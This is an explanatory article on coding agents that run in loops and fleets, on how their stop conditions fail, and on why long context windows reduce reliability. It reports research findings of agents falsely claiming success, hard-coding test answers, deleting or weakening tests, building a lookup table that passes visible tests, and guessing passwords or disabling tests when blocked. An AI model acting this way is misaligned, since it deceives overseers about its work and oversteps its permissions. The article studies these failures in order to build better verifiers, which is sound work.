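# Coding agents that run in loops and in parallel: how they fail, and why context-window limits matter

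## What looping and parallel coding agents are

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools to read and edit files and run commands and tests. GitHub (2026) describes its own agent, Copilot CLI, as planning a task, editing files, running tests and repeating until the job is done. The simplest way to use such an agent is one request at a time, with a person reading each result before making the next request. Many developers now leave an agent to work through task after task alone, or run dozens or hundreds of agents at once on the same code. Both arrangements use the same few parts, which can be introduced with the example of a very small repair.

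### One request, from prompt to report

Suppose an online shop lists ten products per page, and a function named `page_count` calculates how many pages are needed. A test is a short program that runs code on a known input and compares the result with the correct answer. The test for `page_count` uses 20 products, so the correct answer is 2. The function returns 3, the test fails, and a developer asks a coding agent to "fix the failing `page_count` test".

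The developer's request first goes to the harness, the ordinary program around the model. The harness combines the request with its standing instructions and a description of the available tools to form a prompt. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. It first outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here, the input is the command that runs the test. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result ("expected 2, got 3") to the end of the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model's next tool call reads the source file, where the code divides the number of products by ten, drops the remainder and adds one.

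The agent deletes the "add one", and the test passes. It then runs the test suite, the project's full collection of tests, and a different test fails because the function now returns 2 pages instead of 3 for 21 products. Programmers call this a regression, meaning that a change broke something that used to work. The agent edits the function again so that the division rounds up, and the suite passes. The model's next output contains no tool call, only a report of what was wrong and what it changed. The harness treats the lack of a tool call as the end of the job and waits for the developer.

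The model retains nothing between calls. The agent has only the conversation that the harness sends and any files it reads again. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including its own earlier output. Days of file listings and test logs will fill it, and many harnesses then replace the conversation with a shorter summary, which is called compaction.

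The example also depends heavily on its verifier, meaning whatever decides whether the work is correct. Here the verifier is the 21-product test. Without it, the agent would have stopped after its first edit and reported success, and the shop would have lost the last page of some of its listings.

### From one working copy to the shared code

The repaired function so far exists only in the developer's folder. Most software projects use a version control program such as Git to keep their files and the history of changes in a repository. A commit is a saved set of changes in that history. A branch is a separate line of commits that keeps work in progress out of the main code. A merge combines one branch with another. If two branches change the same lines in different ways, Git stops the merge, and a person or an agent has to decide how to combine them.

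Teams usually review changes before merging them. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can read, comment on, and accept or reject. Continuous integration is a service that automatically builds the project and runs its tests whenever someone proposes a change, on a machine other than the author's. An agent can do most of this sequence without help. According to GitHub's documentation, when a developer uses the `/delegate` command, Copilot works on a remote machine, creates a branch and opens a draft pull request, and it keeps working if the developer turns off their laptop.

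Git also allows several working copies of one repository, called worktrees, each in its own folder and on its own branch. Two agents in separate worktrees can both edit `paging.py` without changing each other's copy, and any conflict between their edits comes up later, when the branches are merged.

### Loops

After the page-count repair, the harness waited for a person. In a loop, the harness instead restarts the agent or makes it continue working until a stop condition is met.

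Copilot CLI's autopilot mode is a commercial version of this. According to GitHub, after the first instruction the agent goes from step to step until it determines that the task is complete, a problem blocks it, the user presses Ctrl+C, or it reaches an optional limit on continuations. GitHub recommends setting a limit to prevent runaway loops, especially in scripts where nobody is present to intervene, and uses ten in its example. Each continuation costs money because it sends more tokens through the model.

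Autopilot keeps the agent going through successive steps, unlike two options that are easily confused with it. The option `--allow-all` lets the agent use every tool, file path and web address without asking, but the agent still stops for the user at decision points. The option `--no-ask-user` only suppresses clarifying questions. GitHub advises combining autopilot with full permissions, which include altering and deleting files, because otherwise the harness denies every action that needs approval and the task may stall. GitHub recommends autopilot for well-defined jobs such as writing tests or fixing continuous-integration failures, and warns against it for exploratory work or features without a clear goal.

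Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has `/goal`, which keeps the agent working towards a stated end condition, and `/loop`, which runs a prompt repeatedly. A sample request in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* also sets up a loop, in which the agent runs the type checker, a program that finds mismatched kinds of data, and keeps fixing errors until the check passes or two rounds in a row make no progress. This stop condition depends on the type checker's output, whereas autopilot's first stop condition depends on the agent's own judgement.

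Loops also differ in what they carry over from one round to the next. Some continue the same conversation. Others, including the bare shell script that programmers call Ralph, start each round with an empty conversation, so the agent has only its prompt and the files on disk to work from.

### Fleets

A fleet is several agents working at the same time on one project. Usually an orchestrator, which may be an agent or a script, splits the task, starts sub-agents on the parts and combines their results. Each sub-agent has its own context window.

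GitHub's *Run multiple agents at once with /fleet in Copilot CLI* describes how Copilot runs agents in parallel. The main agent breaks the request into work items, identifies which depend on which, and sends out the independent ones together. It keeps checking whether they have finished, sends out the next wave, and at the end verifies and assembles the results. One of GitHub's examples is a database change with four items: a new schema, the data models that depend on it, and the request handlers and integration tests, which both depend on the models. Only the last two can run at the same time, so the fleet needs three waves where a single agent needs four steps. GitHub's *Running tasks in parallel with the /fleet command* says that a sequential task may not benefit at all. Refactoring a dozen unrelated files is a much better fit.

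Sub-agents under `/fleet` cannot read the orchestrator's conversation, so the prompt that starts them has to contain, or point to, everything they need. They also share one set of files with no locking. When two write to the same file, the later version replaces the earlier one without an error. GitHub tells users to assign each agent its own files.

Claude Code's dynamic workflows are built for larger numbers. The model, Claude, writes a short JavaScript program for the task, and the harness runs that program in the background. The program might ask one sub-agent to list every file in a folder, start a further sub-agent for each file on the list, and collect the answers. Since the script cannot touch files or run commands, the sub-agents do all of the actual work. Anthropic contrasts this with the two other ways of using several agents in Claude Code:

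| | Sub-agents | Agent teams | Dynamic workflows |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| What determines the next step | Claude, turn by turn | A lead agent, turn by turn | The script |
| Where intermediate results go | Claude's context window | A shared task list | Variables in the script |
| Usual scale | A few tasks per turn | A handful of long-running agents | Dozens to hundreds of agents per run |

The bottom row follows from the middle one. An orchestrating agent that receives every result in its own conversation soon runs short of context. A script has no context window to fill, and only the final answer reaches Claude's conversation.

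By default, at most 16 agents run at once, though users can raise this limit to 256, and a single run can start no more than 1,000 in total. Unless the user asks for something else, Claude aims for fewer than ten agents, and Claude Code displays a warning if a run schedules more than 25 or looks likely to use more than 1.5 million tokens. For migrations across many files, Anthropic suggests giving each agent an isolated copy of the files, which prevents the overwriting that can happen with `/fleet`. If an agent stalls, the harness restarts it from its original prompt without the record of the first attempt, but any changes the first attempt made to files remain. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says runs can last for hours or days, and advises new users to start with a small task because runs use substantially more tokens than ordinary sessions.

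### How much one agent can do

How long a job a person can sensibly hand over depends first on how good a single agent is. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long it typically takes a human, that a model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the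 November update added tasks that take humans far longer, and gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months.

METR explains the calculation on the same page as its warning. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the outcomes. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

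p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half. Anyone who wants 80% has to accept shorter tasks, of length h · 4^(−1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a human, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

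The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating attempts in a loop could therefore help only with the mixed third, and only if the verifier could tell a good attempt from a bad one. If every attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

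A long task, as METR defines it, is one that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Adding agents to a fleet gets more of these short, separate tasks done, but does not obviously help with a long one. Even on short tasks, small error rates add up. If a fleet converts 500 files and gets each one right 95% of the time, about 25 files come out wrong.

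People who leave agents unattended would presumably like to know the 99% horizon. METR does not report one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR (2026) put the error in the 50% horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the strongest models of the time. The trend deserves more confidence than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

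METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work because they are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score most of them. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, which unattended loops usually lack. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

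Figures from inside AI companies are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart would predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

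Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code. Naam acknowledges estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for the full tenfold difference, a three- to fourfold gap remains, and the messiness of real work seems the most likely reason.

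## How a loop runs and how it decides that work is done

In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a technique that he named Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. The original is one line of shell script, which Dex (2026) reproduces in *A Brief History of Ralph*. In words, it is:

```
repeat forever:
    start a new agent with an empty conversation
    give it the text of PROMPT.md
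    wait for it to exit
```

The prompt is the same in every round, so one agent can pass information to the next only through the project's files. Suppose the online shop's `plan.md` lists two unfinished features, sorting by price and filtering by price. Notes on Huntley's explanation, *The Ralph Wiggum Loop from First Principles*, describe a prompt instructing the agent to study the specifications, find the plan, pick the most important task, complete it, update the plan and commit.

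In the first round the agent reads `plan.md`, picks sorting, edits the listing code and runs the tests. One test fails because products with equal prices change places between pages. The agent fixes this, and the suite passes. It marks sorting as done in the plan, commits its changes and exits. The shell then starts a new agent, which picks filtering. Its only information about the sorting work comes from the code and the mark in the plan.

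Osmani (2026), in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, recommends keeping tasks in a structured file with a pass-or-fail field for each, and making every task small enough for one session. *Ralph Wiggum under the hood*, BAML's recorded session on the technique, explains that tasks should be small because it is better to limit the work in each round than to persuade a model to keep going. According to Thoughtworks (2026), starting with an empty context avoids the loss of quality in long conversations but uses many more tokens. A fresh start also discards whatever the agent did not write down, and compaction prevents only some of that loss.

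The bare loop has no way to detect that the plan is finished. If Ralph runs too long, it adds things nobody asked for, such as support for post-quantum cryptography, which Huntley calls "overbaking". Dex once used a Ralph loop to make a company's messy front-end code follow a written standard. After six hours the agent reported that it had finished, and colleagues mostly liked the result, but the pull request soon ran into merge conflicts and the team never merged it. Dex's team now runs such loops once a night and merges one small change each morning.

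### Looping inside one session

Anthropic also offers a version that stays in one session, a plugin called *Ralph Loop*. It uses a stop hook, a small program that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to end the session:

```
repeat:
    let the agent work until it tries to stop
    if it has output the phrase "DONE": end the session
    if this was round 10: end the session
    otherwise: send it the same prompt again
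```

The agent keeps its conversation as well as its files, so it does not have to reread everything each round, but the conversation keeps growing. Dex objects that keeping the conversation misses the point of Ralph, which is to divide work into small pieces with separate context windows.

### Five ways to decide that work is done

Every stop condition can end a loop too early or let it run too long.

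| Stop condition | Ends the loop too early when | Lets the loop run too long when |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The agent's own judgement | the agent takes part of the work for all of it | the agent keeps rechecking finished work |
| A completion phrase | the agent outputs the phrase before it has finished | the agent finishes but words the phrase differently |
| A second model that checks a goal | the conversation contains a convincing false report | proof of success never appears in the conversation |
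| Passing tests | the tests miss part of the task, or the agent weakens them | a test cannot pass, for example because a file is unreadable |
| A cap on rounds, time or tokens | the task needs more than the cap allows | the agent finished or got stuck long before the cap |

A script can easily check for a completion phrase, but the phrase proves only that the model output it. The plugin's instructions, which GitCode's *Ralph Loop Command* reproduces, tell the model not to output the phrase falsely to escape the loop, presumably because the developers expected that some models would. Panaversity, a training site, points out that the plugin looks for an exact match, and advises users to rely on the cap on rounds for safety.

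According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, Claude Code's `/goal` command uses a second model, which is small and fast, to check the user's condition after every turn. If the condition does not hold, Claude starts another turn. The goal clears when the condition holds, when the checker judges the goal impossible, or when a turn fails on an error that the user has to fix. Daily Dose of DS's *Claude Code's /goal Command* explains that the checker decides by reading the conversation, so if the agent writes that the tests pass but never runs them, that statement is the checker's only evidence. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends numeric conditions, such as a score of at least 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, with a limit of five tries.

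### Stopping too early

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) uses the term "agentic laziness" for when an agent stops partway through a long, multi-part task and declares it done. Its example is an agent that addresses 35 of the 50 items in a security review. Anthropic does not say how often this happens. When the items are in a list, a script can count the unfinished ones and start the agent again, but most programming requests don't come with such a list.

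In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) measured early stopping on requests of this kind. They gave nine current models 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same code, with two to four hours per request. A separate verifier graded every step using tests that were mostly hidden from the agent. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 57% of its steps but completed 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks.

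Agents rarely ran out of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. The researchers labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

When an agent said without reservation that a step was complete, that was therefore only weak evidence that it was. The verifier rejected 57% of the steps reported this way, compared with 65% of all steps. But the reports were wrong much less often for some models than others, at 26% of the time for Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7.

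Using a stop hook to send the agent back to work may not be enough to fix this, because passing and failing sessions by the same model on the same step lasted about equally long. They differed mainly in what the agent checked its work against. In a task on web-page layout, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but sized some elements wrongly. Only 2 public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 hidden tests. In a task on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a successful Opus 5.5 run built an existing conformance suite and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failing Gemini 4 Argon run tested its code against only one other program.

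### Reports of success that are false

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims of success with the databases they were supposed to change. The data included 9,876 simulated customer-service runs and 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps such as email and shopping. Agents falsely claimed success at the end of 45% of failed airline customer-service runs, 48% of failed retail ones and 75.8% of failed AppWorld runs.

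These percentages are shares of failed runs. Most of the customer-service runs succeeded, so false successes made up about 6% of all customer-service runs. The AppWorld figure comes from much older models, such as GPT-4o, and excludes runs in which the agent gave no verdict on its own work, so it is poor evidence of how often current coding agents falsely report success.

The share was only 3% in a third set of customer-service tasks, on telecoms, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check may have suppressed false claims, but cautions that there was only one such setting, with 15 false successes.

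In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 of agents' reports from real coding sessions with the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Some of these errors were small, such as a wrong count of files. But in a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

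If a loop relies on a second model to check its work, that model must be able to detect false claims of success. Advani asked five models to judge customer-service runs and scored each model by how often it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64, even though some tests gave the judges the full task specification. Confident wording misled the judges. A simple classifier trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs scored about 0.83.

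Newer results are more encouraging. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the session's records. It caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they just asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Checking specific claims against the relevant logs seems much more useful than asking for an overall impression.

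### Running too long

Agents often keep working after they have finished a small repair. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after each of an agent's steps and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on every version. In their main experiments, a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. Agents spent most of these steps running tests and reading code. Across all settings, 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct version later broke it and ended with a wrong one.

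Some of this extra work is useful, because the agent cannot see the hidden tests and has to check its code another way. To estimate how much of the work a loop could cut, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models and calculated what would have happened had each run stopped earlier. Their best practical rule stopped the agent once its own tests had passed twice on the same version of the code. In 386 new runs, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the share of solved tasks by one percentage point, though the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a loss of more than two points.

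Asking the agent whether to stop worked badly. At its first passing test, the main model chose to submit its work in only 6–7% of 439 cases. In most of the other cases, its code was already correct. Using a fresh copy of the model as judge saved 14%, while the two-passes rule saved 21% on the same runs.

These findings seem to conflict with the early stopping that Zeng and colleagues measured. Task size probably explains much of the difference. A small repair is often correct at the first edit, so further checks find little, while a request that takes hours has many requirements that the agent's own tests never cover. The models also differ, since Yang, Xue and colleagues used open models with extended reasoning switched off where possible.

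Agents also continue when they cannot succeed. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles to 102 solvable repair tasks. In one case, the agent had no permission to change a source folder. The study tested eight models in 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agent gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, yet a third of the runs used all 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests.

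To address this, the researchers gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human and told them that they could leave a task incomplete. The share of runs that hit the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. One smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool and barely improved. In a Ralph loop, the script would also have to detect the request for help. Otherwise it would start another agent, which would run into the same locked folder.

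### Passing the check without doing the task

Tests are a better stop condition than the agent's opinion, but an agent can pass them in ways the developer did not intend. In the page-count example, the agent could hard-code the answers, returning 2 for 20 products and 3 for 21, instead of calculating them by division. It could also delete the failing test, skip it or change the expected answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls the first behaviour "visible-test overfitting" and the second "test-oracle tampering".

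*ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that a model could pass only by cheating. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that can be solved honestly: building 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the specification required. Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied greatly.

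In the most blatant case, an agent was building a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program chose between versions by their visible scores, so it selected the table.

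Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often the agent built each feature separately, and the features failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not handle columns from a joined table. *SpecBench* counts both the tricks and these failures as "reward hacking", which is a broad use of the term. Much of its gap between visible and hidden scores reflects an inability to build a coherent program, which helps explain why weaker models had larger gaps, while *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating among stronger models.

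The experiment included a loop modelled on Ralph. With Claude Code, the visible score exceeded the hidden score by 43–48 percentage points under this loop and two other, more elaborate ways of searching for a solution. More rounds did not reliably close the gap. Showing the agents more tests narrowed it from 35 to 9 points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

### A bad goal and a better one

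Suppose the shop's developer wants customers to be able to filter products by price, and types:

```
/goal all tests pass
```

The suite has passed since the page-count repair, and no test mentions filtering. The condition therefore holds before the agent has written any code. If the agent adds a test for the filter and that test fails, deleting it would satisfy the goal again. A better version is:

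```
/goal Customers can filter products by price, as specs/filter.md describes.
Done means:
- pytest reports no failed or skipped tests, and its output appears here
- "git diff main -- tests/acceptance" prints nothing
- filters that match 1, 10 and 11 products give 1, 1 and 2 pages
If something outside the project blocks you, stop and say what you need.
Stop after 8 turns.
```

The test output has to appear in the conversation because the checker reads nothing else. The `git diff` command shows any changes to the developer's existing acceptance tests, including any that weaken them. The three product counts cover the point where one page becomes two, where `page_count` went wrong before.

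The agent could still write special cases for 1, 10 and 11. To catch that, the developer can keep a few more cases out of the agent's reach, such as 37 products on 4 pages, and run them in continuous integration before merging. The agent must also be unable to change the result. When Zeng and colleagues attacked their own benchmark, they found that a background process could overwrite the file containing the score, so they moved the score to a channel the agent cannot write to.

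### What a runaway loop costs

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes the "unattended runaway", a loop with no stopping rule tied to the task, no way to detect a lack of progress and no budget limit. How fast it spends money depends heavily on the model and its price. In *SpecBench*, 873 hours of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cost $30,192, or about $35 an hour, while 754 hours of Claude Code cost $1,655, or about $2.20 an hour. At those rates, each agent left looping for a 60-hour weekend would cost roughly $2,100 with Codex or $130 with Claude Code.

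A loop inside one session also gets more expensive as it goes, because the harness sends the whole conversation with every call. If each step adds *a* tokens, then *n* steps send a total of

a · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 2,000 tokens per step, 50 steps send about 2.6 million and 100 steps send about 10.1 million. Twice as many steps use four times as many tokens. Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, as Yang, Xue and colleagues assume in their main calculations, the second run costs about three and a half times as much as the first, leaving aside the model's output.

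Ralph avoids this growth by emptying the conversation, though each new agent has to read the plan and the code again, which adds to the cost. If rounds are similar in length, ten cost about ten times as much as one, so a cap on rounds gives a fairly predictable budget. Inside one session, a cap on tokens or money is safer than a cap on turns, because later turns cost more.

A step cap doesn't have to interrupt ordinary work. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98.5% of runs with no obstacle, or only a temporary one, finished within the 80-step cap. But a cap can stop a stuck agent much later than necessary. On average, the evidence of a lasting obstacle was complete after seven or eight steps, so a run that continued to the cap wasted about 90% of its steps.

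A check for lack of progress can end such runs sooner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests stopping the run and handing the saved work to a person or an orchestrator if the last three outputs or file states are identical, or if the edits shrink towards zero. It also recommends a hard cap, typically 20–50 rounds, and counts a run as successful only when the verifier confirms the goal. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a harness that also records "complete" and "blocked" separately from reaching a limit. A developer can then tell whether the agent finished, needs help or ran out of budget.

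## Why an agent becomes less reliable as its context window fills

When an agent works for hours in one session, its conversation keeps growing, which causes three problems. The conversation can eventually exceed the context window, which is the maximum length the model can accept. Well before that, sending the whole conversation with every call gets expensive. Accuracy can also fall while much of the window is still empty, and this problem is the hardest to notice because it produces no error message.

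### Window sizes

The leading models now have context windows of about one million tokens. OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists one million, with up to 128,000 for output. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has one million tokens shared between input and output, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. The News' *How Google Gemini 4 Argon transforms enterprise AI* reports the same size for Gemini 4 Argon.

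If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a conversation with GPT-6 Astra reaches the input limit after 461 turns. The harness then has to compact the conversation, start a new one or stop.

Google equates a million tokens with about 30,000 lines of code, according to Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*. Many commercial projects are far larger, so an agent has to choose what to read even when its window is empty.

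A product may also give the model less than the advertised window. Android Authority describes complaints that chats in the Gemini app lost earlier instructions and code long before they reached a million tokens. One user put the working limit at about 16,000 tokens, which Google had not confirmed, while others said that Google's AI Studio provided the full window. A coding agent can have the same problem, because its harness decides how much of the conversation to send to the model.

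### What long-context tests ask

Most of the recent scores come from two tests. In MRCR v2, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. In the eight-needle version, eight of the requests are identical, for example all asking for a poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce one of the eight poems, such as the sixth. The score is the average similarity between the model's answers and the original texts.

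GraphWalks fills the window with a list of connections between points in a network. For some questions, the model must find the points a given number of steps from a starting point, which requires a search through the list. For others, it only has to find the points that lead directly to a given one. The F1 score falls when the model misses correct points or includes wrong ones.

The MRCR scores below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The GraphWalks scores are for the search questions and come from Anthropic's system card, as reported by Agentpedia.

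| Model | Test | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2 | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2 | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |

Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, scored 95.2% on GraphWalks for inputs between 256,000 and one million tokens, according to NDTV Profit. Because this is one score for the whole range, it does not show how much the model's performance declines as inputs get longer within it.

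Models have quickly become better at using long inputs. In 2023, *Lost in the Middle*, by Liu and colleagues, showed that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the input. In July 2025, *Context Rot*, by the database company Chroma, found that 18 models became less reliable on simple tasks as the input grew. Earlier in 2026, AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* listed MRCR v2 scores at one million tokens of 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra has almost closed that gap.

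Even a near-perfect score on MRCR is weak evidence that a model can do some of the things a coding agent has to do, because the test question names the text to find. Suppose the shop's developer says at the start of a session that `page_count` must keep its current parameters because another program calls it. When the agent edits that function a hundred turns later, no question directs the model back to the instruction, so it has to connect the edit to the instruction by itself.

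### How attention gets diluted

More text can make the right text harder to use because of how language models weight the tokens in their context. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to help produce each token. Attention scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current position and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The model then combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights.

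Suppose that one relevant token scores *m* points above *n* distractors, which all have the same score. The weight of the relevant token is

w = e^m / (e^m + n)

With *m* = 10, e^m is about 22,000. The relevant token gets a weight of about 0.69 among 10,000 distractors, 0.10 among 200,000, and 0.02 among a million. The token is just as relevant each time, but the distractors together take a larger share of the weight. To keep the token's weight at 0.69 with twenty times as many distractors, its score has to rise by ln 20, or about 3 points.

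Distractors that resemble the right answer do much more harm. Suppose the agent has read `paging.py` four times while editing it, so the window holds three outdated copies of a line as well as the current one. If all four get the same high score, then even with only 10,000 other tokens in the window, the current line gets a weight of 0.22 and the three old copies together get 0.67.

This picture is heavily simplified. A real model has dozens of layers, each with many parallel attention mechanisms, and it can still find a fact if only a few of those mechanisms pick it out. The contributions of many irrelevant tokens can also partly cancel out, so a weight of 0.10 doesn't mean a 10% chance of a right answer. Training on long inputs teaches models to score relevant tokens further above irrelevant ones, and some designs multiply the scores by a factor that grows with input length.

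Other designs restrict what some layers can attend to. *Gemma 4*, a primer on Google's open model of that name, describes full-attention layers alternating with layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. A smaller window contains fewer distractors, and with 1,000 instead of 200,000, the formula gives the relevant token a weight of 0.96. But a sliding-window layer cannot directly attend to an instruction from the start of the session, so the full-attention layers have to carry that information forward.

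The formula leaves out that an agent can also search the project and read the file again, which puts a fresh copy at the end of the conversation. The agent can't do this for an instruction that exists only in the conversation.

### Separating length from difficulty

Agents fail more often in long sessions, but that alone doesn't show that length causes the failures, because hard tasks also take more turns and fill more of the window. To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to keep the task the same and change only the amount of other text.

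MRCR comes close to isolating the effect of input length, because the question stays the same while the surrounding conversation grows. When the input roughly doubled, GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall from a perfect score tripled, from 8.5 to 26.2 points. GraphWalks isolates length less well, because a longer input also means a larger network to search.

Evidence from programming is weaker. *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild libraries in another programming language. It gave them a specification and four example tests with correct answers, then scored their programs on hidden tests. Some of the finished programs failed the four examples. The paper attributes this mainly to "contextual drift", in which an agent loses track of requirements as its run gets longer. But an agent may remember a test and still be unable to write code that passes it.

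Zhang and colleagues also ran the same models on the same tasks under two harnesses. On the Python-to-JavaScript tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 26% under OpenHands-bash and 44% under Mini-SWE-Agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 51% and 55%. They think better context management in Mini-SWE-Agent probably explains the difference. This is doubtful, because the public version of Mini-SWE-Agent is deliberately minimal and just appends each result to the conversation. The comparison does show that the harness matters, though it mattered much less for the strongest model.

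Some evidence also suggests that length is not the main cause of failure in current agents. In the sessions that Zeng and colleagues recorded, failing ones lasted about as long as passing ones by the same model on the same step.

A team can measure the effect on its own code by running 30 past tasks that have reliable tests. It would run each task twice with the same model and harness, once from an empty conversation and once after 300,000 tokens of old logs and file listings from the same project. Any consistent difference in pass rates would come from the extra text. Thirty pairs would reveal a large effect but could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points.

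### The cost of rereading

If each of 200 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 400,000 tokens. Because the harness resends all of it with every call, the model processes

2,000 · (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40.2 million

input tokens over the whole session. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the session would cost about $322 before any output.

Caching removes most of that cost. The provider stores the intermediate results that the model computed for the conversation so far. If the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the model reuses those results and computes only the new part. With Fable 5.2, reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. The 400,000 new tokens then cost $3.20 and the 39.8 million repeated ones $7.96, or about $11 before any charge for storing the cache. With Gemini 4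 Neon, cached tokens cost $0.15 per million instead of $3, according to NDTV Profit, so the same session would cost about $7 instead of $121.

But if the cache expires while the agent waits an hour for a slow build, the next call at 400,000 tokens costs $3.20 with Fable 5.2 instead of $0.08.

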